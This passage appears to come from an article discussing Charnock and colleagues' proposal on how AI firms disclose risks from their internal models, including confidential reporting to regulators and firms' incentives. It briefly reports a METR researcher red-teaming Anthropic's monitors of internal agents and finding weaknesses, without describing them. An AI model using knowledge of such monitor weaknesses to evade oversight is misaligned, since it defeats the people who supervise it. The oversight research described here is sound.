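Charnock and colleagues take the risks of disclosure seriously. The most unusual is that disclosure could intensify a race between firms. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might hurry to do the same. This is a safety reason for secrecy even if nobody copies a design or evades a filter. The risk is much smaller when a company tells a regulator rather than the public, so Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only a rough summary, or telling regulators and other trusted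 outsiders in confidence.

They also warn that a duty to publish could discourage a firm from looking for problems, since it would have to report what it found. A firm might also point to a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own. Confidential reviews reduce the first risk but do less about the second, because firms already know a good deal about one another.

Outside scrutiny can help the firm being examined. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could then fix them without publicly disclosing how they worked.

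The proposal does less to ensure that firms are honest. Charnock and colleagues think firms have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But they also expect firms to be reluctant to reveal poor safeguards, which outsiders would struggle to discover without access to the models. Until the risks are clearer, they would also let each firm decide what to publish and what to share privately, which preserves much of the discretion that caused the problem.

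In May 2026, however, METR published a report on the risks of internal models after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let it examine their most capable ones. Participation was voluntary, so a firm with something to hide could have declined.
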